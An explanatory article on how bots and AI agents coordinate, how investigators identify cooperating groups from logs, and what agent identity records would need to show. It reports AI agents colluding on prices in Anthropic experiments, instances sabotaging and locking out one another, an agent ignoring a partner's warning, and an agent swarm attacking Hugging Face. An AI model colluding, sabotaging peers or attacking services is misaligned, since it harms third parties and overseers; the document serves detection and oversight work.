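# Multi-agent bot interaction and how to identify which bots are cooperating

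## What it means for bots to cooperate

A bot is software that acts online with little or no human direction as it runs. Bots index web pages, post on social media, set prices and trade shares, and those that run on language models now also book travel and write code. Many of them work in groups. A single company may run the whole group, or bots built by strangers may meet and start to act together. Identifying cooperating bots means using the records they leave to work out which of them belong together and what connects them. A shop that suspects a ring of fake reviewers has this problem, as does an AI company that needs to know which of its own systems took part in an incident.

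### Bots, agents, accounts and controllers

An agent is a bot driven by an AI model that plans and takes several steps towards a goal. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. An image classifier has little agency, while a language model that can plan a holiday, book it and send the emails has much more. An instance is one running copy of an AI system, with its own context and history. Two instances of the same model share the same training, but each has no record of what the other has done unless someone connects them.

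The controller is the person or organisation on whose behalf a bot acts. The deployer is the organisation that runs an AI system for its users. It may not be the organisation that built the system. Microsoft, for example, put OpenAI's models into its own products. An account is an identity registered with a service. Often the service can see only the account, which a person, a script or an agent may be operating.

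Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew wide attention early in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by the security firm Wiz that found roughly 17,000 people behind its agents, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz also found that the platform had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Zhang, Mei and colleagues, in *Agents in the Wild*, followed 27,269 Moltbook agents over nine days and classed 13.7% of them, some 3,700, as coordinated puppet clusters. That share is compatible with an average of 88 agents per person, because someone who owns 88 agents may give them unrelated jobs, and the average may also come from a few owners with very many agents. Common ownership is a reason to look for coordination, but it doesn't establish it.

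Conversely, many instances may use one account. A company's customer-service account might start a new instance for every conversation. Chan and colleagues describe agents that call copies of themselves to do parts of a task, and in 2024 they knew of no method to tell when an agent had created such a sub-agent.

Security researchers use the term "Sybil attack" when one party poses as many by creating many identities. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) studied the problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers serve one another directly. These networks guard against faulty or hostile members through redundancy, for example by storing a file on several machines in the hope that most are sound. If one machine can appear as fifty, all the copies may be on that machine. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible, except under assumptions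 about resources and coordination that he considered extreme and unrealistic. We therefore can't infer much about the number of parties from the number of accounts unless someone has checked who is behind them. A Sybil attack also doesn't require bots, since one person can run a dozen accounts by hand.

### Four explanations for bots that act alike

Suppose that twenty accounts on a shopping forum praise the same coffee grinder within an hour.

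One controller may be running all twenty accounts. If so, they should share traits unrelated to coffee, such as registration dates, network addresses or periods of silence. They don't need to read one another's posts, so hiding half of the accounts from the other half should not change what they post. The text may come from a single batch. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces six posts by six X accounts, all matching a batch of comments that one ChatGPT account had generated.

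Alternatively, the bots may have exchanged messages. Twenty agents with twenty owners could agree on the grinder in a group chat or through a note in a shared file. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) covers both routes, defining a multi-agent system as one whose agents interact through direct channels or by modifying a shared environment. If the bots did exchange messages, at least one message should precede the posts, and the accounts may have divided the work, with one posting about the price and another about the noise. Closing the channel should break up the pattern, whoever owns the accounts.

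Tacit coordination needs no messages because each bot watches what the others do and responds. If the twenty agents have instructions to attract readers, an agent that finds two popular posts about the grinder has a reason to write a third. The posts should then appear in sequence, each late enough for its author to have seen earlier ones, and an agent that could not see those earlier posts should not join in. A single hour of this pattern is weak evidence of tacit coordination. The evidence is much stronger if, over many days, the others keep responding in the same way when one bot changes its behaviour.

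The twenty accounts may also have nothing to do with one another. Perhaps the manufacturer cut the price at noon and each account reacted separately. In that case, the posts should bunch after the price cut, many accounts outside the twenty should have reacted too, and the same twenty would have no reason to praise another product together next week. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) uses the term organic synchronization for users who converge in this way without explicit coordination. With AI agents, the common cause may also be a prompt or a model. If twenty people each ask an agent to recommend a present for a coffee drinker, and all the agents run on the same model, they may well recommend the same grinder in much the same words. If the model is the cause, a fresh instance given the same request and no contact with the others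 should recommend the grinder too.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two agents' decisions become correlated only if information passes between the systems that determine them, but that this information can come from a common cause or process as well as from explicit communication. They add that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for agents to work together. The hour of grinder posts, taken alone, is consistent with all four explanations.

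These explanations can also overlap. One controller may run agents that message each other, and a paid burst of praise may draw in real customers who copy it. Cooperation is hardest to distinguish from coincidence when agents act on similar prompts. Twenty agents that receive the same prompt from one controller are carrying out a common plan, but twenty agents whose users happen to type similar prompts independently are not. The posts could be identical in both cases, and only records of who sent the prompts would show the difference.

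### Cooperation, coordination and collusion

Bots coordinate when their actions depend on one another or on a common plan. They can do this by exchanging messages or by adjusting to each other's behavior without communicating. Bots that react independently to the same price cut are not coordinating, even if their actions look alike.

Researchers often use the word more loosely. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, surveyed 125 papers on coordination in social media and found that working definitions tended to follow the researchers' detection technique. Some are based on how often two accounts retweet the same post, others on whether accounts take the same action within minutes, and a few require a shared intent. The one closest to the sense given here is a "surprising lack of independence". *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour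 on Video-First Platforms* (2025) gives Mannocci and colleagues' own definition as a group of users who perform synergic actions in pursuit of an intent, where "synergic" means that the actions reinforce one another. This definition is broad enough to include viral trends, which they class as coordination without orchestration. They concede that the field still lacks a statistically grounded definition. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) makes some progress towards one by treating coordination as a hypothesis to test against independent behaviour.

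Mannocci and colleagues quote a definition from 1988 work on human organisations that identifies coordination with the extra information processing that several actors must do when they pursue goals together and that a single actor would not need. This definition is useful because the extra processing often leaves something to find, such as a message or a list of who does what.

Cooperation is narrower than coordination because it requires the parties to act together towards a goal that they or their controllers have. Hammond and colleagues mention two pricing bots on Amazon that in 2011 adjusted their prices in response to each other until both were listing a biology textbook at $24 million. The bots were coordinating, since each one's price depended on the other's, but it is hard to see how either seller benefited.

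Collusion is coordination against the rules or interests of those outside the group. Hammond and colleagues note that it has no universal definition, though most definitions involve secrecy and harm to a third party. Lawyers and economists separate explicit from tacit collusion by whether the parties communicate. This distinction may not apply well to agents, whose communication can be very different from that of humans.

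Collusion is also one of three failures in their taxonomy of multi-agent risks, which classifies failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and how far their objectives agree. Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to align their behaviour. Conflict occurs when agents whose objectives differ but partly overlap fail to cooperate. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between competitors in a market. The taxonomy also names seven causes of such failures. Agents may know different things or have no way to rely on one another's promises, and training or competition may favour agents that behave badly. Connections between agents can spread errors, and their reactions to one another can spiral out of control. A group may also develop goals or capabilities that no member has alone, and a system of many agents gives attackers new openings.

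Miscoordination can make bots on the same side look unconnected to an investigator. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, then had both make way for emergency vehicles. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. An investigator who judged by similarity of behaviour might have concluded that the two had different goals.

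Platforms differ on which kinds of coordination break their rules. In 2018 Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for groups that work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. In June 2020 teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve places at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then did not attend. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this under its policy, since the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not set out to mislead Facebook's users. Mannocci and colleagues also cite Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign that Google and Twitter classed as an influence or information operation. Reddit recognised the same material as low-quality and one-sided but did not treat it as a violation.

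Most cooperation between agents exists because someone wanted it. A controller may split a job among several agents because its parts have to happen at the same time, because one agent could not do it all, or so that the others can continue if one fails. Personal assistants negotiate meeting times for their owners. Even a swarm, a large group of agents that coordinate with little human direction, may do routine work. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* gives the example of hospital admissions, though the article appeared after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Detecting that agents are coordinating therefore doesn't show whether their coordination is harmful.

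### Who is looking, and which records they have

Several kinds of observer may want to know whether the twenty accounts belong together, and they start from very different material.

| Observer | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Registrations, log-ins, network addresses, posts and times on its own service | Prompts, the model behind an account, activity elsewhere |
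| Provider of a tool or service, such as a booking site | The requests that agents send to it and its own replies | The rest of the agents' work |
| Deployer | Prompts, outputs and tool calls of the instances it runs, if it keeps them | What becomes of the output afterwards; agents that others run |
| Regulator | Whatever the law allows it to demand, sometimes from several firms | Anything that nobody recorded |
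| Outside researcher | Public posts and their times; data that platforms release | Log-ins, network addresses, prompts |

The deployer can see the most about the agents themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that it can in principle see every input and output of the systems it runs, though it may choose not to store them. Some deployers offer business customers a no-logging option, though Google still kept logs for 72 hours under the version it offered at the time. People who run a downloadable model on their own hardware have no deployer, so it is possible that nobody else has these records.

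OpenAI's misuse reports illustrate what the deployer's view can add. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts that wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and reached ChatGPT through VPNs, services that mask a user's network address. A platform that received only the finished comments would not have known either fact. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links a cluster of ChatGPT accounts to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. The cluster produced posts for Rybar's own channels and apparently also for X and Telegram accounts not openly connected to it.

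But a deployer can directly observe only the activity on its own service. In another case, OpenAI found comments from one cluster of ChatGPT accounts on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn, so each platform held only part of the group's output. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), such activity is seldom limited to one platform and not always limited to one AI model, so a deployer may also hold only part of the output.

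A regulator can sometimes combine evidence held by different parties. The CFTC, which oversees derivatives markets in the United States, collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers. Chan and colleagues suggest something similar for agents. If an agent's transactions carried an identifier, a regulator with reports of a scam could trace the agent and ask its deployer to investigate. Outside researchers mostly work from public posts and occasional releases, such as the archive of information operations that Twitter opened in 2018. In the coffee grinder example, they would have only the twenty texts and the time each was posted. The platform could add log-in records, and the deployer could say whether the texts came from one conversation.

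### How to score a detector

Say a detector examines 1,000 accounts, 20 of which form a group. It flags 30 accounts, and 15 of these are members. Four measures describe how well it did:

- The false positive rate is the share of unconnected accounts that the detector flags: 15 of 980, or about 1.5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are members: 15 of 30, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of members that the detector flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
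- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one; 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Even at a false positive rate of 1.5%, half of the flags are wrong because unconnected accounts outnumber members by 49 to 1. AUROC doesn't depend on that ratio, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if most of the accounts it flags are unconnected.

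## How agents work together and what traces they leave

The traces a group of agents leaves depend on how its members work together. Suppose a shopping site needs descriptions of 20 coffee grinders, and two agents write ten each, with no grinder described twice. An orchestrator may have assigned the grinders, or the agents may have agreed on the split by messaging each other. They may also have claimed grinders one at a time on a shared list, or each may have looked at the site and picked grinders that had no description yet.

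An investigator wants to find two kinds of link between instances. A lineage link is a record that one instance created another. A contact link is a record that two instances communicated, directly or through a shared file, page or board.

### An orchestrator and its sub-agents

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task into parts and hands them to other agents. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026), a draft written for the body that develops internet standards, lists the messages this requires. The orchestrator sends a subtask and the sub-agent acknowledges it. The sub-agent may then report progress or pause to ask for authorisation. It returns a result unless the orchestrator cancels the subtask first. The orchestrator has to know every sub-agent, but they don't have to know of each other. In the grinder example, each sub-agent would receive ten names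 and might never learn of the other ten.

AI models keep no memory between calls, so the software around them has to pass the conversation history, intermediate results and task state from one call to the next. A deployer that stores this material has a record of the instructions and results. If each sub-agent has its own identifier, the record also links the orchestrator to each one, forming a star-shaped graph with the orchestrator at the center.

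The shopping site sees only two streams of submissions, perhaps from one account or network address, and not the instructions behind them. An outsider who can see when each piece of work appears may notice the extra time that a lead agent spends combining both agents' work. CooperBench (2026), a project that tests pairs of coding agents, timed pairs in which the lead had to do this. In the median task, the ordinary member finished after 2 minutes 12 seconds and the lead after 4 minutes 23 seconds. In pairs without a lead, the two agents finished after about 2 minutes 39 seconds and 3 minutes 26 seconds.

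### Peers that exchange messages

Peers need one another's addresses, which they may get from their controller or from a registry where agents list what they can do. They mostly exchange proposals, questions, promises and status updates. The grinders would need only one message proposing a split and one accepting it.

If both agents have the same deployer, that deployer can hold a record of the whole exchange. Otherwise, each deployer has its own agent's copy, and an investigator can check whether the copies match. The service that carries the messages has access to the sender, recipient and time of each message, and sometimes its content. A registry may have a record showing that one agent looked up the other shortly before their first contact. The shopping site and the public see only the descriptions.

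Agents can also use messages to pass work down a chain. An agent that accepts a subtask may hand part of it to another agent, which may in turn do the same, so the last agent may never have had contact with the one that started the job. Reddy and colleagues want future protocols to preserve the identity of whoever authorised the task through every step. Without that, an investigator who has only the last exchange may mistake an intermediary for the source.

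### A shared place for notes

Classical multi-agent research called this arrangement a blackboard. Its best-known early example is Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s. Separate programs for sounds, words and sentence structure wrote their guesses into a shared data structure. Each program watched for entries it could improve, and a scheduler chose which one ran next. The programs never called each other and only needed to be able to find and read the board.

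Today's boards are task lists, scratchpads, forums and code repositories. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combined a board with messages. Every four minutes, each coding agent reported its finished work, test evidence, obstacles and next steps, and the software broadcast a combined summary to the team. Between rounds, agents could send questions to each other's mailboxes.

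A board normally records who wrote each entry and when. But a contact link also requires that another agent read the entry, and many shared documents keep a history of edits but not of views. In those cases, the investigator knows only that the second agent could have seen the first agent's entry. The deployer can often find out whether it did, because an agent has to make a tool call to open the board. If the board is public, outsiders can see the entries too.

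A board can outlast the agents that wrote on it. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built teams of coding agents that turned repeated problems into rules, which their software stored outside any one agent's memory. In one run, the software enforced a single rule about code review 211 times across 12 proposed changes. The researchers also tested a set of rules with new agents working on a different product. These agents passed 25.4% of behavioural tests without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. The set of rules links the old agents to the new ones, but they had no private history in common, so a search for messages between them would find nothing.

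### Agents that only watch each other

In tacit coordination, an agent doesn't need to know who the others are. In the grinder example, each agent checks the site before it starts and skips whatever already has a description.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. There were then no messages to examine, so the evidence has to come from the order of events. The deployer may have records of an agent looking up its rivals' prices and then changing its own. The marketplace can also see these look-ups, but the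 public can see only the prices.

Real groups often mix these arrangements. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls a system hybrid if it has both an orchestrator and messages between peers. The paper also covers independent agents, which work separately until a program combines their outputs. These agents may have lineage links to a common parent but no contact links to each other.

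An outsider can often tell from the finished page that the two grinder agents did not choose independently. If each had picked 10 of the 20 grinders at random, the chance of no overlap would be 1 in 184,756. Agents running on the same model would probably overlap more than random pickers. But any of the four arrangements could produce a split with no overlap, and the outsider usually lacks the records needed to tell which one did.

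| Arrangement | Traces with the deployer | Traces with the service used | Traces an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and sub-agents | Lineage links, instructions and results | Requests from several agents, perhaps with a common account or address | Divided work, sometimes with a late step that combines it |
| Peers that message | The messages, or one side's copy if the deployers differ | Message carrier: sender, recipient and time; other services: only the requests | Divided work |
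| Shared notes | Tool calls that read or write the board | Board's host: entries, edits and perhaps views | Entries and times if the board is public |
| Observation only | Look-ups of others' actions and what the agent did next | Look-ups and actions in order | Public actions and their times |

### Bidding for tasks and joining coalitions

The arrangements above don't specify which agent gets which task. Reid Smith's contract net protocol of 1980 assigns tasks by bidding. A manager announces a task, the agents able to do it submit bids, the manager awards it to the best bidder, and the winner reports back when it finishes. If one agent offers to describe ten grinders in four minutes and another offers to do it in six, the first gets the batch. The second may get the next batch if the first is still busy.

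Bidding, unlike other arrangements, leaves a record of agents that contribute nothing to the product. An agent that bids and loses appears in the manager's records, but an investigator who reconstructs the group from its output will miss it.

Research on coalition formation covers which agents should band together and how they should divide what they gain. For example, suppose several identical agents can each earn $100 from a job that requires a $70 data feed. An agent working alone makes $30. Members of a coalition can share one feed, but each pair spends $15 on coordination. A coalition of *n* agents therefore makes 100*n* − 70 − 15 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 dollars.

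| Members | Total | Equal share | Added by the last member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $30.00 | $30 |
| 2 | $115 | $57.50 | $85 |
| 3 | $185 | $61.67 | $70 |
| 4 | $240 | $60.00 | $55 |
| 5 | $280 | $56.00 | $40 |
| 6 | $305 | $50.83 | $25 |

Admitting a lone agent creates a surplus if the agent adds more to the group than the $30 it would make alone. The fourth agent adds $55, but with equal shares the first three would each drop from $61.67 to $60, so they do better by keeping it out. If the newcomer instead accepts $45, it still makes $15 more than it would alone, and the other three get $65 each. The sixth agent should stay out because it adds only $25, less than it would make alone.

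Even a profitable coalition may not be the best one available. Five agents make $280 together, but a group of three and a separate pair would make $300 in total. Twenty agents can split into groups in more than 51 trillion ways, so neither the agents nor an investigator can compare them all. In this example, the investigator might do better to ask the supplier of the data feed, who would see several subscribers cancel while their work continued.

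### Pairs of coding agents

The $15 in this example is an assumption. Language-model agents gain from working together only if the second agent adds more than coordination takes away, and in some tests it has added less.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add one feature to the same program, working on its own copy and seeing only its own instructions. The researchers chose features that were compatible but touched overlapping code. The agents could message each other at any time and take up to 100 actions each. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and counted a success only if the result passed the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent had to add both features.

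GPT-5 succeeded on 315 tasks alone and 183 as a pair, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 307 alone and 168 as a pair. Across all five models, total successes fell 46%, from 1,039 alone to 558 in pairs. The paper's figures for this drop range from 30% to about 50%, partly because one adjusts for task difficulty.

Messaging made no significant difference to success, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on it. It did reduce conflicts between edits. When agents sent a plan in their first message, 29.4% of pairs had conflicts, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write edits that did not fit together, because they had never discussed what the code should do.

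The researchers read 50 failed runs closely. In 42%, the main cause was that one agent ignored work its partner had clearly announced. The main cause was a broken promise in another 32% and a breakdown in communication in the remaining 26%. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which one agent warned that an addition would cause a conflict and the other replied that it would add the complete section anyway. Messages are therefore good evidence of contact, but an investigator still has to check them against what the agents did.

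Splitting the work doesn't inherently hurt performance this much. In the later conference version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three.

Some of the failures, however, were due to flaws in the benchmark. Du and colleagues found that in 183 of the 652 tasks, passing the tests required something that the instructions had left out or left ambiguous, such as the exact wording of an error message. Removing these tasks raises all the scores, but peers still do worse than one agent.

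The newer results below also include pairs with more structure. In CooperBench's May 2026 runs, one agent led, and the pair shared a task list and scratchpad. In Relic, the two agents were equals, but the software enforced rules they had adopted.

| Test | Model | One agent | Two peers | Structured pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues | GPT-5 | 315 of 652 (48%) | 183 of 652 (28%) | – |
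| Khatua and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 of 652 (47%) | 168 of 652 (26%) | – |
| CooperBench, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 362 of 652 (56%) | 329 of 645 (51%) | 390 of 636 (61%) |
| Du and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 of 47 (55%) | 13 of 47 (28%) | 28 of 47 (60%) |

GPT-5.5 lost far less from pairing than GPT-5 had, but its peers also had a shared code repository, which may explain part of the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 still lost half of its successes. Relic led the single agent by only two tasks, too few to show that the pair was better.

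In the May runs, the structured pair solved far fewer tasks without its shared notes. It solved 31 of 50 sampled tasks with all features on, 20 of 48 without the task list, and 15 of 46 without the scratchpad. Among peers without this structure, 32% of pairs submitted identical code. Both agents had copied from the shared repository until they had the same feature and had lost the other one, so the task failed.

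### Anthropic's swarms

Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents also reviewed one another's findings. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Separate agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

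The swarm found about three times as many flaws per token as the separate agents. But roughly half of its finds were outside the core directories where Anthropic had confined the separate agents. Within those directories, the two methods performed about equally per token. The swarm's advantage may therefore come largely from its freedom to choose where to look. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so running both was worthwhile.

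Anthropic then had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Every model produced poor games, and assigning roles or appointing a "CEO" made little difference. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because the agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also working on each other's files. An investigator who looked for co-edited files would have found fewer links among the Opus 4.8 agents than among the Opus 4.6 agents, even though the Opus 4.6 agents were much less coordinated.

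Much of the contrast with CooperBench comes from how far agents depend on one another's work. If one agent misses a security flaw, the others can carry on. In CooperBench, a wrong guess about a partner's code can break both features, and the game had many such dependencies. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern across 260 configurations with matched computing budgets. Compared with a single agent, groups did up to 80.8% better on financial analysis that divides into parts and 39% to 70% worse on planning where each step constrains the next. Adding agents also tended to worsen results once a single agent scored above about 45%. This is only a tendency, since the full statistical model accounts for 37% of the variation and GPT-5.5's structured pairs in CooperBench are an exception.

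The model and the way the team is organised also matter. One project in Ren and colleagues' study was to build an instant-messaging application. Across ten ways of organising the team, DeepSeek V4 Pro's best score on this project ranged from 43 to 90 out of 100, while GPT-5.5's stayed between 86 and 96.

Larger groups tend to do worse at tasks with many dependencies. In a small experiment with 46 CooperBench tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30% with four. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for teams that act in a physical or simulated space, average success fell less, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 changed comparatively little. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) attributes part of the disadvantage of larger teams to unstructured communication and suggests that adding structure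 can limit it.

Agents that share a model and have similar contexts can also produce matching output without coordinating, so even a distinctive match doesn't prove contact. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

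Frequent contact between agents does not always mean they are cooperating. Anthropic had three instances of the same model convert one program into three different languages on the same server, without telling them about each other. The instances began to sabotage one another's work with every model tested, and in many runs one locked the others out. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents first held a performance contest and the losers gave up their own assignments. The records of such a run would show frequent contact from the start, so an investigator would have to read what the agents did to each other's work to see when the sabotage stopped.

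## What identity records would have to show about a group

Lineage and contact links help an investigator only if someone has recorded them, and at present each deployer and service keeps its own records in its own format. Several proposals would give agents IDs that accompany their requests, but most of these proposals would identify each agent without showing which other agents it is working with.

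### An ID for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving every instance of an AI system an ID made up of an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a string unique to one instance. In its simplest form, it joins a code that all instances of the system share to a code that only this instance has. The attributes are any other information about the instance, such as its deployer, its past incidents or the system card (the developer's published description of the system). The ID can contain the attributes or link to them.

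The model for such records is an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the maintenance history of one Boeing 747 as well as facts about all 747s. Existing credentials don't identify individual agents in this way. A user account lumps together everything that a user's agents do. An API token, which a program presents to an online service, usually identifies a user or device, and only to that service. A name in the request is weaker still, whether the developer or the agent chose it, because any other program can use the same name.

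The most useful attributes for finding groups are relationships between instances. Chan and colleagues suggest that each instance's ID link to its ancestors (the instances that created it) and its descendants (those it created). They give the example of an influence campaign in which one instance creates many others, each writing to a different person. The messages might have little in common, but the IDs of the instances writing them would all link back to the same ancestor.

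A deployer that issues such IDs has to decide when a new instance begins. If a user has the model generate a second answer and then continues both conversations, the two branches share a past but no longer affect each other, so each gets its own ID with a link to their common ancestor. A saved conversation keeps its ID when the user reopens it. A composite, which combines several existing instances into a new one, gets a new ID that links to each of its parts, since the parts can also continue separately. If someone trains a system further, the new version gets a new system code that links to the old one.

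These rules work only where the deployer can see what happened. If a user's own software combines the outputs of two instances, the deployer sees two ordinary instances and has no reason to issue an ID for the composite.

### Tracing scam calls

Chan and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how lineage links could be used. A user starts an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers, and tells each to place calls through a telephone service. Each sub-agent presents an ID that names its deployer and links to the original agent, and the telephone service stores the ID with its record of the call.

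Some victims complain, and the telephone service notifies the police. The police learn from the call records and IDs which deployers to approach, and may obtain a warrant for their logs. They then follow the ancestor links from the separate callers to the original agent and its user.

The police could also try to trace the sub-agents' network addresses through internet providers, so the paper claims only that IDs would save time here. They would do so only if the sub-agents presented them, and the scammer could choose deployers that don't issue IDs or run the agents without a deployer. The telephone service could then refuse access to agents without an ID.

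Lineage records work in this case because every caller descends from one agent. If the scammer's agent had obtained its list of victims from someone else's agent, the ancestor links would not have led to that other agent.

### Five agents and two graphs

Suppose Ana is preparing an online guide to coffee grinders. Her orchestrator, A0, runs with a deployer called North. A0 starts sub-agents A1 and A2 with North, and A3 with another deployer, South. Each sub-agent receives its instructions when it starts and posts its finished work directly to Ana's site.

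Ben repairs grinders and has never heard of Ana. His agent, B1, also runs with South. It has left a question about burrs, the discs that do the grinding, in a public spreadsheet. A2 comes across the question and answers it.

| Instance | Deployer | Controller | Parent | Model version | Task | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | North | Ana | None | North-4 | Prepare the guide | 10:00 |
| A1 | North | Ana | A0 | North-4 | Collect prices | 10:02 |
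| A2 | North | Ana | A0 | North-4 | Find burr sizes | 10:02 |
| A3 | South | Ana | A0 | South-2 | Summarise reviews | 10:03 |
| B1 | South | Ben | None | South-2 | Find spare parts | 09:40 |

| Time | Instance | Action in the spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11 | B1 | Writes: "Which models take a 54 mm burr?" |
| 10:14 | A2 | Reads the question |
| 10:15 | A2 | Writes a list of four models |
| 10:19 | B1 | Reads the list |

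The "Parent" column gives the lineage links, and the spreadsheet entries give the only contact link:

```
Lineage links                Contact links

        A0                   A0    A1    A3
      /  |  \
    A1  A2  A3     B1        A2 ---- B1
```

The lineage graph has a group of four, with B1 on its own. The contact graph has a pair, A2 and B1, and three unconnected agents. An investigator asking who worked on Ana's guide needs the lineage graph. If A2's list was wrong, the contact graph shows who else may have relied on it. Merging the two graphs would put all five agents in one group, and Ben's agent would appear to be part of a project that Ben doesn't know exists.

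The contact graph would also look different if the sub-agents had reported their results to A0. Those reports are contacts, so the graph would connect all five agents, with B1 linked to Ana's team by a single exchange. An investigator who treated every connected set of agents as a team would count B1 as a member.

Neither deployer can draw both graphs alone. North knows that A0 created A1 and A2 and sent a request to South, but it can't see A3, the instance that the request started. South runs A3 and B1 but can't tell that A3's parent is A0 unless A0 supplied its own ID. Establishing the contact link between A2 and B1 requires North's records of A2 and South's records of B1, or a spreadsheet host that logs who reads what.

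### The fields that a group record needs

The example would go wrong in a different way without each of these fields.

| Field | What an investigator would get wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Controller | If Ana started another agent by hand, it would look like a stranger's |
| Parent | Nothing would show that A0 started A3; grouping by controller instead would add every unrelated agent that Ana runs |
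| Model version | A3 and B1 might phrase things alike because they run on the same model, and this could pass for evidence of contact |
| Task | If a friend's agents also worked on the guide, neither controller nor parent would connect them to Ana's |
| Shared resources | A2 and B1 never message each other directly, so their link would disappear |
| Messages | The record would show that both agents used the spreadsheet but not that one answered the other |
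| Times | If B1 had left for good at 10:12, it could not have seen A2's answer, but the record would not show this |

The controller field doesn't settle who is legally responsible for an agent.

Recording the resources each agent uses is more practical than recording every pair of agents that might have met. If 1,000 agents each open the same board once, the log needs 1,000 entries, while there are 499,500 possible pairs. But most of those pairs will not have exchanged anything. Agents that only read a shared weather page, for example, are not connected by it. The record therefore has to show whether each agent read or wrote to a resource, and which version it read.

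An investigator also needs to know who made each entry. The only evidence of A3's parent might be what Ana's software reported to South. The entry is more reliable if North logged a request from A0 to South, South logged the start of A3 a moment later, and both logs contain the same request number.

Even a complete record of contacts doesn't show whether the agents cooperated or, as in Anthropic's three-agent experiment, sabotaged one another.

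### What current specifications record

The open-source project AGNTCY develops infrastructure for agents from different makers. Its *Identifiers* defines IDs for entire multi-agent systems, as well as for single agents and MCP servers (programs that give agents access to tools and data). Each ID comes with metadata, including cryptographic material, that lets another party check it. Ana could therefore have one ID for her four agents.

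This would help a service tell whether it was dealing with Ana's system, but the definition doesn't provide for a list of members or a record of what they did. Someone also has to create the ID, so agents that find one another on a public board wouldn't have one unless they or their controllers asked for it.

In Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, an agent's provider publishes an agent card with the agent's name, address, skills and accepted log-in methods. Other agents read the card to decide whether and how to contact the agent. The card describes a service that may run thousands of instances, so two requests that lead to the same card may come from different instances or serve different controllers. The document list in *Web Bot Auth* from the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, includes an individual proposal for a registry and a card for bots that sign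 their requests.

AGTP, a proposed protocol for agents, comes closest to the list of fields above. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) arranges the protocol's identifiers in layers. The agent and its owner have identifiers that last for the agent's operational lifetime. Sessions and tasks have optional identifiers, and individual requests, responses and actions also have their own. Another layer records the evaluation before an action and the resulting decision, such as permitting the action. Because an agent's identifier lasts so long, it may cover several instances in the sense used here.

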